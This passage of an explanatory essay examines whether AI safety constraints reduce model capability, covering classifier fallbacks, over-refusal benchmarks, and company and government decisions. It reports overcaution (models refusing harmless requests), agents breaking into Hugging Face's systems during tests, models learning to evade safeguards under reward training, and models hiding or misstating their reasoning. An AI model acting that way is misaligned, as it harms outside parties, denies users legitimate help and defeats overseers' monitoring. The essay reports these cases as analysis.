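Over the next two months, Anthropic made the classifiers more precise. On August 7, it announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results and explain symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to an Opus model, by then usually Opus 5. Anthropic considered Opus 5 less dangerous in biology, so that model answered biology questions itself. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 had passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, by 61 points to 60. By that measure, people who used Fable 5 with its fallback were no longer getting the higher-scoring system.

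Version 5.1 followed at the start of September. Anthropic now let Fable users search for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. It expected the cybersecurity classifiers to cause about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66, compared with 62 for Fable 5 and 63 for Opus 5, and found that the fallback models wrote about 4 percent of the output. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the new version's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It had kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at hacking.

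### The same weights on the same test

With version 5.1, Anthropic also published the comparison that outside testers couldn't make in June. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. When Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened, an Opus model finished the task. Apart from chance, the safeguards lowered the public model's score by 5.1 points. The gap would probably be smaller for office work and larger for virology.

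This is strong evidence that a safeguard can greatly reduce the performance users get without making the model itself less intelligent. It is little help in judging the effects of safety training, though. Mythos 5 is still constrained, since Anthropic trained it to behave according to the company's values and lifted its safeguards only in some areas. If that training reduced its capability, Fable 5 has the same loss, so it wouldn't show up in a comparison of the two. According to the system card, some outside evaluators test versions without harmlessness training. Scores for those versions on general tests would be more informative.

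Without the classifiers, most people would probably have had to keep using Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos 5, since Anthropic had kept its previous Mythos model from the public in April because of its hacking ability. A programmer who used Fable 5 in June therefore got a much better model than Opus 4.8 most of the time. A biologist still got Opus 4.8 for most questions, and often got no answer if she used the API without switching on the fallback.

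## How the argument has affected AI companies' decisions

When Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable, it said it was responding partly to customers' complaints about the safeguards. Companies' motives are often less clear. A company may relax a restriction because it thinks the restriction makes its model less intelligent. It may also do so because users are annoyed, a rival is less strict, a new government disapproves, or a better safeguard has become available.

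The best evidence that the argument changed a company's decision is the company's own statement that it did, followed by employees' accounts and internal documents. But companies like to give reasons that please customers, so a public statement is more convincing when insiders independently say the same. A change made soon after criticism is weak evidence on its own, because companies update their models every few months and face constant criticism.

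A company that says refusals made its chatbot less useful is accepting a complaint about how well the chatbot serves users. To accept that safety made the model less intelligent, it would have to say that the model had lost knowledge or reasoned worse.

### Meta and Llama 3

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and reported that it wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of a set of ordinary requests. *Llama We Doing This Again*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes doubts that the rate was that low in real use. In February 2024, in *Behind Meta's Effort to Make Llama 3 More Engaging*, Kalley Huang described asking Meta's assistant how to kill a car's engine and being told that promoting harmful or illegal activities was not acceptable.

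People who worked at Meta told The Information that senior leaders and some Llama 2 researchers thought the model was too "safe". According to a longer extract on Slashdot, they also said that Meta had made Llama 2 cautious to prevent public relations disasters. The restrictions were therefore partly commercial from the start. Reuters' *Meta plans launch of new AI language model Llama 3 in July* (2024) relayed that researchers wanted Llama 3 to at least give some context on controversial questions.

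Meta confirmed much of this when it released Llama 3 in April. Meta (2024) wrote that developers had complained about models refusing harmless requests, and explained that language models tend to overgeneralize. A model that learns not to explain how to kill a neighbor may also refuse to explain how to kill a computer program. To correct this, Meta trained Llama 3 on examples that showed the difference.

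Meta then added that "as a result", Llama 3 was its most helpful model and had new capabilities, "including improved reasoning". Read literally, this means that reducing refusals improved the model's reasoning, which comes close to the claim that safety constraints limit intelligence. But in a separate announcement, Meta (2024) described more likely causes. Llama 3 was trained on seven times as much text as Llama 2, including four times as much code, and Meta had also improved its post-training. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell whether reducing refusals also improved the model's reasoning.

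Meta and its employees agree that complaints about refusals influenced the company's decisions, which is strong evidence that they did. The only evidence that Meta thought refusals had made Llama 2 less intelligent is one loosely worded sentence.

### An outside measurement

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much several companies had changed. The researchers had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on which of the rewritten requests were really harmless. This produced 80,000 test requests, including one about legitimate ways to protect assets from discovery. The researchers also picked out about 1,000 hard requests that at least three leading models had refused.

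The table shows the percentage of the hard requests that successive models refused.

| Family | Oldest | Next | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 96.0 (Llama 2) | 37.7 (Llama 3) | 3.0 (Llama 3.1) |
| Claude | 99.8 (Claude 2.1) | 91.0 (Claude 3 Opus) | 43.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4 (March 2023) | 38.4 (June 2023) | 12.7 (January 2024) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7 (version 1.0) | – | 88.0 (version 1.5) |

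These rates are much higher than users normally see, because the researchers chose requests that models tend to refuse. Even on the full set of 80,000, Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent.

Models that refused fewer harmless requests often refused fewer harmful ones too. The newer Llama models answered more of the 600 truly harmful requests in the test, and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62 percent of them. Across all 32 models, the rankings by harmful and by harmless requests refused had a correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The GPT-4 models were an exception, since they refused about as few harmless requests as that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but many more of the harmful ones.

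Google went in the opposite direction from Meta and OpenAI. Its Gemini 1.5 Pro refused far more harmless requests than its predecessor but was also significantly safer. The case against refusals, however widely accepted in the industry at the time, had not yet changed Google's model.

### Anthropic and Claude 3

By the end of 2023, Claude 2.1 had become something of a joke for refusing harmless requests. Cui and colleagues cite a discussion on the forum Hacker News about its refusal to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program.

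Anthropic responded in March 2024 in *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which states that trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness "inevitably arise" and that a model trained too heavily for harmlessness may withhold information even when a request is harmless. The company had collected requests that customers and users said Claude 2.1 had needlessly refused, and used them to guide its improvements. In one published example, Claude 2.1 declined on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus outlined a plot.

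On XSTest, an older test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, wrong refusals fell from 35.1 percent with Claude 2.1 to 9 percent with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic used about 200 requests, so refusals fell from roughly 70 to 18. Cui and colleagues argued that this gave the wrong impression, because Claude 3 Opus still refused 91 percent of their hard requests. Both results can be correct, because XSTest consists of easier requests, such as one for Harry Potter's criminal history, and the best models of 2024 could answer nearly all of them. Claude 3 handled the obvious cases, and the larger improvement on difficult ones came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

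Anthropic said it made Claude 3 refuse less often than Claude 2.1 in response to customers' complaints that refusals made its models less useful. Claude 3 was also better at reasoning, but Anthropic didn't attribute that to fewer refusals.

At least some companies continued the trend toward fewer refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer versions of four model families and reports that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often. A newer Qwen model refused slightly more often than its predecessor. The study measured the models' behavior, so it can't show why the companies changed it.

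### OpenAI and adult users

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, on February 12, 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate any subject "without arbitrary restrictions". No idea would be off limits in itself, as long as the model did not cause significant harm, but the model still had to refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy. OpenAI also intended the new version to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request.

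OpenAI said that the free exchange of ideas was necessary for progress and innovation, and that it had acted on outside feedback. This position is close to Eric Hartford's view that users should decide what their tools do, although OpenAI kept more limits. OpenAI was referring to society's progress, and didn't claim that the old restrictions had impaired its models' reasoning.

Some people suspected a political motive for the update, because President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and his allies accused chatbots of left-wing bias. Only the timing supports this suspicion. OpenAI had published the first version of the document the previous May and said the update built on it.

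OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had in May 2024. It attributed most of the improvement to better training and some to the changed rules. The result doesn't show how much refusals fell, because a model can follow the rules better by refusing more in some cases and less in others.

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for people with mental health problems, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many others (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*). He said OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions because it had new tools and had reduced the serious mental health problems. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) linked the decision to complaints that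 ChatGPT had become less expressive.

The plan included erotica for verified adults. When people objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Rivals, including Elon Musk's xAI, had already introduced more sexually explicit chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). Competition may therefore also have played a part, though this is again evidence from timing.

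Altman's statement is clear evidence that OpenAI accepted that its restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful, but a chatbot can become less enjoyable without becoming worse at tasks such as solving physics problems. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent. This supports Altman's claim that OpenAI had better safeguards, but doesn't show how much less useful the restrictions had made ChatGPT.

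Meta and OpenAI both presented better safety work as the way to loosen restrictions. Meta trained Llama 3 more carefully on what to refuse, and Altman said new tools had made OpenAI's earlier caution unnecessary. A company that believed safety training was making its model less intelligent would more naturally have reduced that training.

### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case of the argument influencing a decision, because Musk was complaining about "woke" AI training months before he announced the company in July 2023. His complaint was about truthfulness, which is closer to intelligence than convenience is.

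The result was a new product, the chatbot Grok, so there is no earlier xAI model to compare it with. Grok 4 refuses much less than GPT-5 on Nous Research's test, but a model that answers more questions isn't necessarily more truthful. xAI also found that Grok needed limits. In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI then removed the instruction.

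### Models held back in 2026

Companies have also greatly limited the performance they deliver to users for the sake of safety. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. OpenAI was preparing to release a similar model only to a small group of companies.

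In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped "the pace of safety and alignment", and reports that the company was pausing some work on models.

One source's account supports the stated reason. During tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

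Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said that month that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The report also described a stronger model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. The company explained in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains experimental versions that it doesn't intend to sell, which suggests that it didn't withhold Model 2 for safety. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data.

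The Astra delay was short. On September 1, about three weeks after the first reports, OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, with fewer interruptions from its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as wanting to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were acceptably safe. Caution can therefore serve a company's interests even when it delays a product.

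In each of these cases, a company held a model back because it was too capable. This differs from believing that safety would make the model less intelligent, but the companies still accepted that the public would not get everything the model could do.

### The debate over internal models

By November, some employees wanted to go much further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, some wanted to stop training new ones, and some thought the problem could be solved.

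Much like Wiener, the employees worry that people can't correct a machine if they don't notice a problem in time. One researcher told Mills that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills described two developments behind this fear. Training by reward can teach a model to get around its safeguards when cheating earns a higher score. Researchers have also relied on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version.

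Keeping a model internal would not change its capability. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A company with such a model can use it for its own research and sell products based on the results, while outsiders wait for access. Jeremy Howard objected to this kind of inequality when Anthropic restricted Fable 5, and an internal-only policy would make it much greater.

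Withholding the model from the public would also protect people only from some dangers. Criminals couldn't use the model unless they stole it, but it could still act badly inside the company. Mills reported that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which no restriction on public release would have prevented. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Stopping training, as some employees want, would address this danger more completely, but the company would have to give up much more.

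These are anonymous accounts of a debate, and neither company told Mills that it had decided to keep all its frontier models internal. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could improve security. Some employees still feared that executives would put profits first.

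### Whether safety work pays for itself

Companies have also had reason to believe the opposite, that safety methods make a model more valuable. The main example is RLHF, which researchers developed partly to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred a small model trained this way to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, which gave companies a strong commercial reason to adopt the method.

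Meta also reported that training Llama 3 on people's preferences had greatly improved the model's reasoning and programming. Before this training, the model sometimes worked out the right answer to a hard question but failed to select it. The training taught it to do so, much as post-training had made Olmo 3 more reliable at math problems it could already sometimes solve.

This shows that a method associated with safety can be commercially worthwhile, but not that every use of it is. Preference training pushes a model toward whatever the raters reward, such as correct code, politeness or refusing to help with a burglary. Meta's gains in programming are therefore little evidence about the commercial value of refusals. Customers had disliked many refusals by Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

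Refusals can still benefit a company by preventing something worse. Meta employees said that Llama 2's caution was meant to avoid scandals. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the aims of the Model Spec, along with preventing serious harm. These benefits are plausible, but neither company put a figure on them, and financial accounts don't record scandals that were avoided.

Too much caution may even reduce safety. One argument in the LessWrong discussion of Llama 2 is that its false refusals would drive well-meaning people to uncensored versions, which never refuse. If so, a company could improve both safety and sales by refusing less.

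Companies will adopt a profitable safety method without pressure from regulators. But they can also spend the profits on building more capable models sooner, which is a drawback for anyone worried about the speed of AI development.

### Pressure from the US government

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful when asked for facts or analysis and ideologically neutral, meaning that their developers could not deliberately build in partisan judgments. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that made AI less reliable. It cited, for example, an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders.

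The order turned Musk's complaint about approved opinions into a requirement for models sold to the government. It treated some value training as a defect, but it still constrained developers, since a requirement to be neutral also limits what they may teach a model. Companies remained free to sell other models to everyone else.

It can't explain the earlier changes. OpenAI had revised its Model Spec five months before, and Meta had released Llama 4 in April. According to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*, Meta said the new model refused less than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social issues, down from 7 percent. Meta also wanted to correct a left-leaning bias. Both companies may have expected pressure from the new administration, but that is a guess based on timing.

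The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about something else, whether a supplier may limit what its customer does. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on the court's opinion:

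- In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.
- On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26.
- On March 3, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

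Hegseth wanted obedience, in Wiener's sense, from the company as well as the machine. His demand had nothing to do with Claude's intelligence, and the department had already built Claude into its systems. Anthropic lost a major customer because of the constraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the department cut its use of Claude. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed broad military use, including surveillance of Americans.

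Anthropic's refusal hurt the company but did not stop the military from getting an AI system. Competition can weaken a constraint in this way even if no one believes that the constraint makes a model less capable. Accelerationists and safety advocates both predict this outcome, but safety advocates see it as a reason for rules that bind every company.

But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because of a weakness in its safeguards. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who could use a model. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target".

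Courts have so far split on the Pentagon dispute. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's main decision. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the majority's finding of "ample support" for it. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, interpreted the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

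That reading would justify buying from another company, but Anthropic complains that the government went further and punished it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that on October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.
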